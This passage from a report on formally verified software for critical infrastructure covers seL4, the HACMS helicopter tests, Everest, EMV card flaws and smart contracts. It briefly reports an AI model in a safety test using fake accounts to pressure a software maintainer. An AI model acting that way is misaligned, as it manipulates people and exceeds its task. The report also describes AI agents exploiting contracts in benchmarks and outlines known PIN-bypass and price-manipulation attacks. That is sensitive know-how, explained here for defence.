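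A simple formula shows why the cost matters. Suppose an attacker has several routes into a system. Each attempt by route i costs cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ. If attempts are independent and nobody stops them, the attacker needs 1/pᵢ attempts on average, so the expected cost of getting in by the best route is:

the smallest value of cᵢ / pᵢ over all routes i.

Suppose one attempt on a network costs $168. If better defences cut the chance of success from nearly 100% to 1%, the attacker would need about a hundred attempts, costing $16,800. A hostile government or a criminal gang could still easily afford that, despite the large improvement in security.

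Now suppose a proof reduces the chance of success on that route to zero, and the next cheapest route is to bribe an employee for $50,000. Retrying the software attack will never work, but the system still costs only $50,000 to break into. Models can already look beyond code for a way in. In an AISI test, one used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

The formula overstates attackers' chances in one respect, because a security team that notices one attempt can prevent the next. The lack of defenders in Zero Energy therefore matters a lot. Failures also aren't always bad luck. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, and more attempts might not have helped it.

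But attackers can also wait for a better model. GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in every run it finished, although all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on the same network had failed. An operator that had tested the network only against GPT-5.6 Sol might reasonably have thought it secure.

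## What does the proof of the seL4 kernel guarantee, and did it hold under attack?

As far as public accounts show, the networks and controllers that AI models have broken into all ran conventional software. The best evidence on how a verified system holds up under attack comes from seL4, an operating system kernel, and from a US military programme in which professional hackers attacked a helicopter running it but failed to take control. How much that should reassure a power company depends on what the proof covers and how the helicopter's engineers used the kernel.

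### Why start with the kernel?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It controls which parts of memory each program may use and when each program runs.

A flaw in the kernel can undermine the security of every program that runs on it. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program never reveals its signing key. If a kernel bug lets a photo viewer read the payment program's memory, whoever controls the photo viewer can copy the key without sending the payment program a message. The bank's proof is still valid, but its assumption that no other program could read that memory is false.

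Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, concludes that they must contain thousands of faults, based on an old rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Heiser favours a microkernel, which leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program. File systems, network software and device drivers all run outside it, isolated from one another. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, which makes a proof feasible. A small kernel can still be insecure, and commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical flaws.

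### From a specification to machine code

Klein (2009) presented the original proof, which ran from a specification down to C code. Later work extended it to the binary, so it now connects four descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states in logic what each kernel operation does, without saying how.
2. The executable model adds algorithms and data structures.
3. The C code is what the programmers wrote.
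4. The binary is what the processor runs.

The link between them is refinement. A lower description refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything that the lower one can do:

behaviours(lower) ⊆ behaviours(higher)

Nobody can list all the behaviours of a kernel, so the proof goes one step at a time. The team defines a relation R, where R(a, c) means that state a of the higher description and state c of the lower one represent the same situation. They then prove that:

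- R holds between the starting states;
- whenever R(a, c) holds and the lower description can step from c to c′, the higher one can step from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

It follows by induction that the higher description can match the lower one for as long as the kernel runs.

For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, an abstract specification might require only that the program be ready. The model could take the first program in a queue, and the C code could follow a pointer to the first record in a linked list. R would hold when the list contains the same programs as the queue, in the same order. If the C code forgot to remove a finished program from its list, its next state would not match any state the model allows, and the team could not complete the proof.

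If the code refines the model and the model refines the specification, then the code refines the specification, so an engineer can work out what the kernel will do from the specification alone. The proof also rules out the usual ways of attacking a kernel, such as overflowing its stack or making it read past the end of an array.

The compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, could still introduce errors. seL4's developers use separate tools to prove that the binary it produced means the same as the C code, rather than trying to prove the compiler itself correct. If the compiler made a mistake, that proof fails.

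### Capabilities and isolation

Functional correctness alone doesn't make a kernel secure, because the specification itself may be insecure, like the bank specification that let anyone look up account numbers. The developers therefore also proved theorems about what the kernel's specification allows.

These theorems depend on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to something, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, and grants a set of rights over it. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, and a program can only refer to them by position, as in "the fifth capability I hold", so guessing numbers can't give it access to anything new. A program can pass on a capability with the same rights or fewer, and can later revoke it.

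Most operating systems instead check who is making a request, which allows an attack known as the confused deputy. For example, a company might run a backup service that can read every file on its computer. An employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks the service to back it up into a folder that the employee can read. The operating system allows the copy because the service has permission to read the payroll. On a capability system, the employee would have to give the service a capability for the payroll file, and doesn't have one.

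A water pump might run two programs, a dashboard that staff view over the internet and a controller that sets the pump's speed. The system's designers write a policy that lets the dashboard send messages to the controller and do nothing else to it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains how the theorems apply to such a policy.

Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain more authority than the policy gives it, so the dashboard can't gradually collect the rights it would need to rewrite the controller.

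Integrity limits what a component can change. If the dashboard runs and takes the system from state s to state s′, then for every item x in the system:

if s(x) ≠ s′(x), the policy allows the dashboard to change x.

The dashboard can change its own data, put a message in the controller's buffer and wake the controller. It can't change the stored pump speed. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the controller will respond sensibly to the message.

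Confidentiality means much the same here as it did for the heartbeat server. If the policy allows no information to flow from the controller to the dashboard, changing the controller's secrets has no effect on anything the dashboard can observe.

Confidentiality needs more care than the other properties, because refinement alone does not preserve it. If a specification allows an operation to return any number, an implementation that returns the secret key meets it, since the key is a number. The developers had to settle choices left open in the specification before the confidentiality theorem could carry over to the code. The theorem also requires a more restricted configuration than the integrity theorem does, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

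Another result concerns availability. On most systems, a malicious program can make so many requests that the kernel runs out of memory. seL4 has no memory pool of its own to exhaust, so a program must use its own share of memory for anything it has the kernel create.

### What the proof cost

Published figures for the size and cost of the project differ, mostly because they count different things. The C code had about 8,700 lines. The 2010 article *seL4*, which describes the original proof, also counts 600 lines of assembly, for the total of 9,300 that ARIA cites. Donaldson puts the refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines and the whole development, including its libraries and frameworks, at about 200,000.

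Klein put the effort for the proof at about 20 person-years. Heiser's figure is 11 because he leaves out the reusable frameworks. ARIA's figure of 27 presumably includes other work, such as designing the kernel or proving the later security theorems.

All of these except Heiser's imply roughly 350 to 450 lines of code per person-year. At 400, ten million lines would take 25,000 person-years. That estimate is too low, because the effort grows with roughly the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

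Dividing a system into parts helps a great deal. If verifying a specification of size n costs n², then verifying k separate parts of size n/k costs:

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

In the ideal case, verifying a system as ten separate parts would take a tenth as much work as verifying it undivided. Heiser warns that the parts' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the undivided system's, and that seL4 itself can't benefit much from being split because its functions depend so heavily on one another. The potential saving is still a good reason to verify a small kernel first and then use it to keep everything else in separate parts.

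Engineers also have to update the proof whenever they change the code. Donaldson notes that re-verifying seL4 after the team added one new kind of capability took about a person-year. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. AI may now make writing and updating proofs much less work.

### What the developers had to assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the guarantee to hold. The foundation, which maintains the kernel, lists these assumptions:

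- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar number on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. Engineers have to verify the drivers of such devices or do without them.
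- The developers thought of every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory to be safe. The proof checker can't confirm this.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The foundation knows that this is false, and timing is the main exception.

The proof also assumes that Isabelle, the proof assistant, checked it correctly. The foundation considers an error in that check much less likely than a problem with the other assumptions.

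In July 2026, two of these assumptions turned out to be wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw in how the kernel managed caches on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory it had unmapped. A second, less serious flaw let one program overwrite a register value belonging to another. Both flaws affected verified configurations, and the first existed in every earlier version.

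Neither flaw contradicts the theorems, which assumed that this code was correct, but a control system could still crash. The two standard toolkits for building on seL4 don't give components the capabilities needed to cause the crash, so many systems were probably safe from it. The developers found several of the problems fixed in that release while extending the proofs to more of the kernel.

The later version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the code that the proofs leave out, and fixed more flaws in unverified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of these flaws. Anthropic presumably found them with its own models, which would make this one of the first tests of seL4 against current AI. The announcement mentions no error in the proved code, as advocates of verification would predict, but it also suggests that AI attackers will concentrate on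 whatever a proof leaves out.

### Which versions have proofs?

Each seL4 proof applies only to particular processors and settings, so a downloaded copy of the kernel may not be verified. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
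|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | yes | no | no |

Virtualisation lets the kernel run a complete older system, such as Linux, inside a sealed compartment called a virtual machine. Time budgets limit how long each program can occupy the processor, which matters for equipment that must react within milliseconds. On x86, the version with virtualisation has no proof, and the July release fixed a flaw in that version that could let an attacker run any code inside the kernel.

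### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme began with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the original helicopter was immune to cyberattack. In 2013 a red team quickly broke into it, reached the flight computer and gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

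Researchers rebuilt the quadcopter first, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code with formal methods. Some of the new code was in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing, so 80,000 isn't a count of lines proved functionally correct. The red team couldn't break into the rebuilt quadcopter.

The helicopter had a flight computer that flew it and a mission computer that handled the camera and the radio link to the ground. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of rebuilding it, in a process that the programme called a "seismic retrofit" because it resembles strengthening an old building against earthquakes:

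1. They put the existing software, unchanged, into one virtual machine on top of seL4.
2. They divided it into a virtual machine for ground communications, another for camera-based navigation, and a separate component for the network.
3. They replaced the communications, encryption and mission-management software with small new components. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, and they assumed that an attacker could take it over.
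4. They analysed whether the components and the permitted connections between them were enough to keep the helicopter safe.

The red team then had six weeks to attack the helicopter and failed to break in. For the next round, DARPA let them start inside the camera's virtual machine, with full administrator rights there and all the code and documentation. They still couldn't get out of the virtual machine or disrupt anything else.

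In February 2017 the programme repeated the attack in flight over Arizona, with two test pilots on board. This time the attacks came from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over an seL4-based drone, and nobody succeeded.

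### How far the result generalises

The camera test is particularly relevant to infrastructure because it examined what attackers could do after an initial break-in. The red team started inside the helicopter's system, as the AI models did in AISI's Zero Energy test, but the red team got no further.

But DARPA goes too far when it calls the hackers' confinement mathematically guaranteed. The developers' own article says that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security. At the time, the integrity and confidentiality theorems didn't cover any version of seL4 with virtualisation, which the helicopter used to contain Linux.

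The engineers also divided up the software, rewrote important parts in a safer language and made the flight computer accept only authenticated commands. A helicopter with the same design and a good unverified microkernel might have survived those six weeks too, so the test doesn't show how much the proof contributed. The proof should matter more against attackers who are better than that red team, since they won't find a bug in the proved code that people missed.

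The method works best when a system's safety depends mainly on which parts can communicate with which. A pump controller or a firewall could be like this, with a fixed job and a few small components that have to be right. A bank is harder to protect this way because its ledger software determines who owns what, and isolating the ledger won't help if the ledger itself wrongly approves a transfer. The developers admit that their approach is less useful when security depends on many large trusted components, or when the connections between them change while the system is running.

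The quadcopter's security design did not cover radio jamming or flooding the radio link with messages. The USB virus did little harm because the design confined it. Malware in the encryption component, which everything else trusted, could have done much more.

### Why bad partitioning wastes the proof

The first step of the helicopter's retrofit added no security by itself. MITRE warns device makers about the same problem, since a design that puts all its software in one seL4 partition gets no benefit from the kernel's ability to keep partitions apart.

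Suppose an engineer moves the water pump's dashboard and controller into one Linux virtual machine on seL4. An attacker finds a flaw in the dashboard, takes over Linux and sets the pump to a dangerous speed. The integrity theorem still holds, because the policy has only one component, which may change its own data, including the pump's speed.

The engineer then gives the dashboard and the controller separate virtual machines, but lets the controller act on any message from the dashboard. The attacker can no longer rewrite the controller, but can send it a command from the dashboard to run the pump too fast, and the kernel delivers that command, as the policy requires.

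A better design puts a small filter between the dashboard and the pump. The filter passes on requests to read the pump's state, but it passes on a new speed only if an operator has signed the command and the speed is within safe limits. An attacker who controls the dashboard can still show staff false readings, but can't change the speed without a signed command. The kernel's proof ensures that the dashboard can't bypass the filter. Somebody still has to make sure that the filter is correct, but proving this for a few hundred lines of code is much more practical than for all of Linux.

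Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, gave a keynote about this gap at the 2026 seL4 Summit. She warns in her abstract that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026).

### seL4 in 2026

seL4 is no longer just a research project. The carmaker NIO has used it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and Heiser reports that it also runs in national security systems. Britain's NCSC has worked with it for ten years and helped to pay for the new Arm proofs. ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy and transport, has evaluated an seL4-based platform for them. That is some way from running a grid on it, but it is the sort of equipment that the hardening proposal would need to protect.

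The proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, while most modern processors have several. If two cores run the kernel at once, one may change data that the other is using, which the existing proof doesn't allow for. A lock that lets only one core run the kernel at a time would prevent this, but Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney found that it can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. The preferred alternative is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of that design for the third quarter of 2028.

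Timing is another gap. One program's memory use changes what is in the processor's cache, and another program may be able to detect this from how quickly its own operations run. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a defence called time protection. At the summit, Sison reported that a new approach had stopped this work from repeatedly breaking the existing proofs, but the verification isn't finished.

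For most companies, the bigger obstacle is that seL4 is hard to use. It comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful deployments have involved its creators or several graduates of their university.

LionsOS, an open-source operating system from Heiser's group, is meant to fix this. It consists of small, separate modules, most with fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Engineers can also reuse a Linux driver inside a virtual machine, though Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices. He expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

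Regulation may be slower to change, because regulators hesitate to require formal verification while the tools are immature, and without that requirement companies hesitate to invest in better tools. A draft European security standard for operating systems originally did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have now accepted proposals from June Andronick of Proofcraft to include proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality.

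## How far have network and financial protocols been verified?

seL4 can stop a hacked dashboard from rewriting a pump controller, but it can't establish whether a command from the network really came from an operator. That depends on protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, and on the code that implements them. Some verified code of this kind now runs in Windows, Firefox and the Linux kernel. In finance the proofs cover much less, and some losses involve things that engineers can't easily put into a specification, such as a fair price.

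### Design, cryptography and parsing

Suppose an operator sends a signed command over the internet to open a valve. An attacker could exploit a mistake in any of these:

- The protocol design. If the signature covers the word "open" but not the valve's number, an attacker can redirect the command to another valve, even if every program involved is free of bugs.
- The cryptographic code. An arithmetic slip in the code that checks signatures might let a forged one through.
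- The parsing code, which splits the incoming bytes into fields such as a length and a command. Heartbleed was a mistake of this kind.

Researchers usually prove a design secure in an abstract model that assumes perfect encryption. Proving that the encryption or parsing code meets its specification is a separate job, often done with different tools. A system can pass one of these checks and fail another.

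### What Project Everest finished

Project Everest was the most ambitious attempt to cover all three. Microsoft Research began it in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. They planned to spend five years building verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, which secures web pages. That software included TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection, and the cryptography and certificates TLS relies on. In *Project Everest*, Brzuska, Fromherz, Kohlweiss and colleagues (2025) look back on what the team achieved.

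The team wrote most of its code in F\*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and translated it into C that other companies could use. Nobody has proved the translator correct, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

HACL\*, the project's cryptographic library, is about 100,000 lines of C. Its proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and some timing leaks. If a program compares a secret code with a guess and stops at the first wrong byte, an attacker can time the replies and work out the code byte by byte. To prevent this, HACL\* marks certain numbers as secret, and the F\* checker rejects any program that branches on a secret number or uses one to choose a memory address.

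The team knew that few companies would accept slower encryption, but matching the speed of unverified code was hard. For AES-GCM, which encrypts over 91% of secure web traffic, the team's verified assembly version was 3,670 times as fast as its verified C version, yet OpenSSL's unverified assembly was another 6.5 times faster. So the team proved OpenSSL's own algorithm correct, including all its optimisations for keeping the processor busy. One team member spent two days convinced that the algorithm was wrong in a corner case, then found a proof that it was right. The verified version runs at least as fast as the original.

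Firefox uses about 17 algorithms from HACL\*, and Python replaced its hash functions with those from HACL\* after a security flaw in the old ones. The Linux kernel uses Everest code in WireGuard, a program for private network connections.

EverParse takes a programmer's description of a message format and generates C parsing code that provably accepts only messages in that format. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used it to check the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves its virtual networks. About 5,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C. When Brzuska and colleagues wrote about it, that code had run for about five years without incident.

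Microsoft's engineers also needed a property that the original proofs did not include. An attacker-controlled virtual machine may share memory with the program that reads its messages. The program could read a length of 10 and accept it, but the attacker could change it to 10,000 before the program reads it again and copies that many bytes. The team therefore proved that the generated code never reads the same part of a message twice.

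These formats often had no written specification, so the team had to reconstruct one from the existing code. They did this for more than a hundred message types, and gave the old and new parsers the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently. Hardening older infrastructure is likely to require a lot of this work.

### What Everest left unfinished

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys and at least one proves its identity. The record layer then uses the keys to encrypt the data. Everest verified its record layer, but not its handshake code. The team wrote a long proof on paper that the handshake's method of deriving keys was secure, but never connected the proof to the code.

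This is a serious gap because if a faulty handshake accepts an impostor's key, even a perfect record layer will send data to the impostor, who can decrypt it.

The Everest team didn't attempt to verify HTTPS itself, with its rules about cookies and which sites may load what. They proved that the format underlying certificates is unambiguous, but produced only OCaml code for it, not the fast C that products would need. Microsoft used Everest's unverified handshake code in early versions of its software for QUIC, a newer transport protocol, but later replaced that code with its standard Windows library.

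Other researchers have since built on Everest's methods to prove the security of a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust. Everest's members also found that an attacker could push a connection back to an older, weaker version of TLS, and the TLS designers fixed this in the standard before they published TLS 1.3.

### Post-quantum code at Apple and Microsoft

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the public-key cryptography now in use. The US standards agency NIST has published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. They are good candidates for verification because their code is new and the mathematics is unfamiliar to most programmers.

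In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its versions of both. These versions are part of corecrypto, a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Engineers wrote a mathematical model of the C code and used a tool to check that the two matched. Another tool translated the model into Isabelle, where the engineers proved it equivalent to NIST's standard in more than 50,000 steps. Apple had also written some routines in assembly for speed, so the engineers proved each of these equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

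Through this verification, Apple found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. On rare inputs, a number would have gone out of range and produced a wrong result. Apple says its existing tests might never have revealed the error.

Apple's proofs assume that the C compiler works correctly. One of the tools couldn't handle every possible message length for ML-DSA, so Apple relied on ordinary testing there. It also used testing, not proof, to look for leaks of secret information.

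Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, engineers write the Rust as they normally would, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean for the proofs. Complete proofs exist for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, and test versions of Windows already use the verified code. AI agents write many of the proofs and help draft the specifications, which people then review and test against official examples.

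Both companies prove that their code follows the standard, but even a correct implementation would be insecure if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind ML-KEM.

### The rest of the network stack

If a water company used all of this verified code, an engineer opening its control page would still depend on software that is unverified in an ordinary installation: the network driver, the TCP/IP software, the name server that finds the right address, the TLS handshake, the certificate checks, the web server and the control program. The 99 flaws Forescout reported were all in the TCP/IP layer.

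A verified parser can reject a message of the wrong length, but the program that uses it may still mishandle a correctly formed message. However, companies can adopt verified components one at a time, and Brzuska and colleagues think this was a large part of why their code reached real products.

### Paying by card without the PIN

Payment cards are a good test of what happens after researchers verify a design. Chip cards use the EMV standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. For *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) spent more than six months turning the standard's 2,000 pages into a formal model.

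They used Tamarin, a program that tries either to prove a property for every possible run of a protocol or to find a run that violates it. In their model, any number of payments can happen at once, and an attacker can read, block or alter every message between card and terminal but can't break the encryption. One of the main properties was roughly this:

whenever a terminal accepts a transaction t, the card has taken part in the same transaction t.

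Here t includes the card number and the way the customer proved who they were. The researchers checked 40 configurations of the standard. Only one of Visa's four contactless configurations had all the properties they wanted. They tested more than ten shop terminals, and none used that configuration.

The worst flaw was in the field the card sends to specify how the terminal should check the customer's identity. In common Visa transactions, this field had no cryptographic protection. A thief with a stolen card could use two phones to relay messages between the card and a terminal, and change two bits on the way. One change marks a PIN as unnecessary, and the other marks the customer's identity as already checked on their phone. The card's version of t then contains a request for a PIN, while the terminal's contains a successful check on the phone, so the property fails. The researchers did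 this in a real shop with their own card, for a purchase of about $190.

They also proposed that terminals request and check a signature that covers the field, and proved with Tamarin that this repair worked. Visa and the banks could have installed it as a software update to terminals, without replacing any modern card. But *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless cards by Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), still lists the flaw as unpatched, based on information from 2023.

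### When the model leaves something out

The 2020 analysis found that large contactless payments with a Mastercard were secure. A year later, the same researchers paid with a Mastercard without entering its PIN. They altered an unprotected identifier so that the terminal followed Visa's rules while the card followed Mastercard's, and then bypassed the PIN the same way they had with Visa cards.

Their earlier proof was valid, but their model did not include the possibility that a payment made under Visa's rules could be sent to Mastercard's network. They added this to the model and verified repairs for it. Mastercard stopped the attack by checking that the identifier matched the card number. But Mastercard left the identifier itself unprotected, and researchers later used that weakness against Maestro cards.

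New features cause similar problems. In *More is Less*, Pavlides, Clee and colleagues (2025) studied features that companies added to contactless payments, and used formal models to look for fixes. Microsoft's summary of a talk on this work, also titled *More is Less*, reports that the researchers made a £25,000 offline payment with a cloned card.

In August 2026 researchers reported that they had bought goods in real shops with expired Visa cards. Paganini (2026) explains in *Your Shredded Visa Card May Still Work at the Checkout* that the attack changes the expiry date, which has no signature. It requires the physical card and two phones. EMV has an optional defence that detects relaying by timing the replies, but TechRadar's *Experts warn expired credit cards can be brought back from the dead* reports that none of the cards or terminals in the tests had it switched on. The researchers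 first told Visa about the attack in May 2025.

Payment companies have a commercial reason to be slow to adopt stricter checks. Hofmeier and colleagues point out that a stricter check may reject honest customers as well as thieves, and lost sales can cost more than fraud. Accepting weaker checks may be sensible for shopping, where a bank can refund a stolen $190, but it would be a bad policy for a power station.

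### A lending contract with a valid proof

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Usually anyone can send it instructions, and nobody can reverse a payment, so mistakes are expensive and developers have good reason to pay for proofs.

Consider a simple lending contract. Savers put in dollars. A borrower deposits a token called ACME as collateral and can borrow up to 75% of its value. Let D be the dollars the contract holds, dᵢ the debt of borrower i, cᵢ that borrower's collateral in tokens, and p the latest price from a price feed. If we ignore interest, a team might prove that after any sequence of loans and repayments:

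- D plus the sum of all debts dᵢ equals the dollars that savers put in;
- immediately after borrower i takes a loan, dᵢ ≤ 0.75 × p × cᵢ.

The proof covers one operation at a time. A loan of x dollars lowers D by x and raises one debt by x, so the total stays the same. A repayment does the reverse. The code rejects any loan that would exceed the limit. So the contract can't create or lose money, and no loan can exceed 75% of the collateral's value at price p.

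Now suppose that p comes from a small automated exchange holding 100,000 ACME and $100,000. This exchange accepts any trade that keeps the product of its two holdings constant, and it quotes the ratio of dollars to tokens as the price, which is $1 at the start. (Real exchanges also charge a small fee.)

1. The attacker buys ACME for $900,000. The exchange now has $1,000,000, so it must keep 10,000 tokens, and the attacker gets the other 90,000.
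2. The quoted price is now $1,000,000 divided by 10,000, or $100.
3. The attacker deposits the 90,000 tokens in the lending contract, which values them at $9 million and would lend up to $6.75 million against them.
4. The contract holds only $5 million, so the attacker borrows all of it and never comes back.

The attacker has spent $900,000 and made a profit of $4.1 million. When the price returns to $1, the savers are left with tokens worth $90,000.

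Both properties held throughout. D fell from $5 million to zero while the debts rose from zero to $5 million, and the loan was under the limit at the reported price. The attacker may not have needed to start with $900,000, because some blockchain services lend large sums without collateral if the borrower repays within the same transaction.

The savers wanted the collateral to be worth more than the debt at a price they could actually sell it for. The program has no variable for that price. Developers can specify an approximation, such as a rule that the contract must average prices over several hours and several large exchanges, and prove that the contract obeys it. This makes manipulation more expensive, but someone still has to judge how much an attacker could spend on moving the average.

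### The Compound liquidations

Something similar happened in November 2020 at Compound, a large lending service on Ethereum. The security company Certora had formally verified Compound's contracts against a list of security principles, and other firms had audited them.

Many Compound customers had borrowed DAI, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Compound took DAI's price mainly from one exchange, Coinbase Pro, where it briefly rose to about $1.30. This made the customers' debts look about 30% larger and put many loans over their limits. Compound's rules let outsiders pay off such loans in return for the collateral, so someone who repaid one DAI could take collateral worth at least $1.30. Outsiders liquidated roughly $90 million of loans.

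It is unclear whether anyone moved the price on purpose. Customers lost much less than $90 million, since the liquidations also cancelled their debts. The contracts followed their rules, and people were actually trading DAI at $1.30. A proof about how the contracts respond to a price couldn't have shown that this was a bad price to use.

### Proving the plan and shipping the code

Other failures come from a gap between a verified design and the program that implements it. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes one. Monad accepts transactions before it has calculated the latest account balances, so it has to ensure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. Proving this in July 2025 took four person-weeks and exposed a design mistake before anyone had written the code.

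The proof covered a model of the fee rules. Shortly before programmers wrote the C++ version, another team changed what the program recorded when it read an account balance, and didn't explain the change well. One computer on the test network crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The developers fixed the problem long before Monad's public launch, and have since proved that the C++ function matches the model. They haven't yet verified the part of the system written in Rust.

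The specification was useful even without a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed the C++ bug when it had only the code and the design document, but found it when given the formal specification and told to look for a counterexample.

### AI agents against smart contracts

Smart contracts are also a convenient test of how well AI agents can attack software, because researchers can copy a blockchain, let an agent attack the copy and count the money it takes. In late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited since 2020. Between them, the models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, taking a simulated $550 million.

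Some of those thefts were probably in the models' training data. The three best models took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training ended. The researchers also tested models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, but one of the models cost $3,476 to run, so searching at random for new flaws barely paid for itself.

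Models soon got better at this. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72% on the exploitation tasks in EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment company Paradigm released in February 2026. GPT-5, which is roughly six months older, scored about 32%. Both studies are now out of date because they came before Mythos Preview and the Astra models. They also don't report separate results for formally verified contracts, so they don't show how much the proofs help.

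### Verifying the software behind zero-knowledge proofs

Blockchains are starting to depend on zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Other computers can check the proof instead of rerunning the program. If the software that creates or checks these proofs has a flaw, people may accept a false result, such as a payment that the program never made.

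The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims to rule this out with machine-checked proofs about the zkVM software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on eight pieces of two widely used systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. The pieces range from adding numbers in a special arithmetic to checking that an item belongs to a large set of data.

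One function computes how much to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. An AI prover showed that the function's output never exceeds a fixed maximum or the distance left to the final size. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both theorems, so they are weak on their own. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, by Runtime Verification, the company that did this work, lists further theorems about the function, including some about its behaviour in boundary cases.

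Where the production code was too complicated for the translation tools, the engineers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler program and verified that instead. Runtime Verification calls one such rewrite equivalent to the original, but the machine-checked proof covers only the rewrite, much like Monad's first proof. The project has verified important pieces of a zkVM but is still far from verifying a whole one.

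Even a perfect zkVM would guarantee only that a contract ran as written, so it would produce a valid proof for the $5 million loan against ACME tokens.

### Ordinary banks

Banks hold far more money than smart contracts do, but have published far fewer proofs. The best-known example is from the 1990s, when a team at the British bank NatWest developed Mondex, a smart card that stored electronic cash. Someone could pull a card out in the middle of a payment, so the team proved on paper that, for any sequence of complete or interrupted transfers:

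- the total on all the cards never increases;
- the total on the cards plus the total recorded as lost stays the same.

About ten years later, several research groups redid the Mondex proof in machine-checked form and found only small mistakes. Unlike a bank's core ledger, though, Mondex was small and new, and it had only one job.

Many large banks still keep their accounts in programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. No major bank seems to have a public proof that its core ledger is functionally correct. The language is one obstacle, but the lack of a specification is probably a bigger one. The rules for interest, fees, overdrafts and old types of account may exist only in the code and in the memories of the people who maintain it. Microsoft's engineers had to reconstruct the rules for about a hundred message formats, and a bank would have to do the same for decades of products.

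A bank could begin by proving a simple property, such as that every payment takes the same amount from one account as it adds to another. This would be worth proving, but it would not rule out payments to the wrong person.

Messages between banks raise the same problem. Most international transfers rely on instructions sent over SWIFT, a network jointly owned by banks. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used the bank's credentials to send orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They requested nearly $1 billion and stole $81 million.

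Those orders came from the right bank with valid credentials, so verified parsing and encryption would not have stopped them. A rule that held every large transfer until a second employee approved it on a separate machine might have stopped some of them. Such a rule could be small enough to verify, like the filter that protects the water pump.

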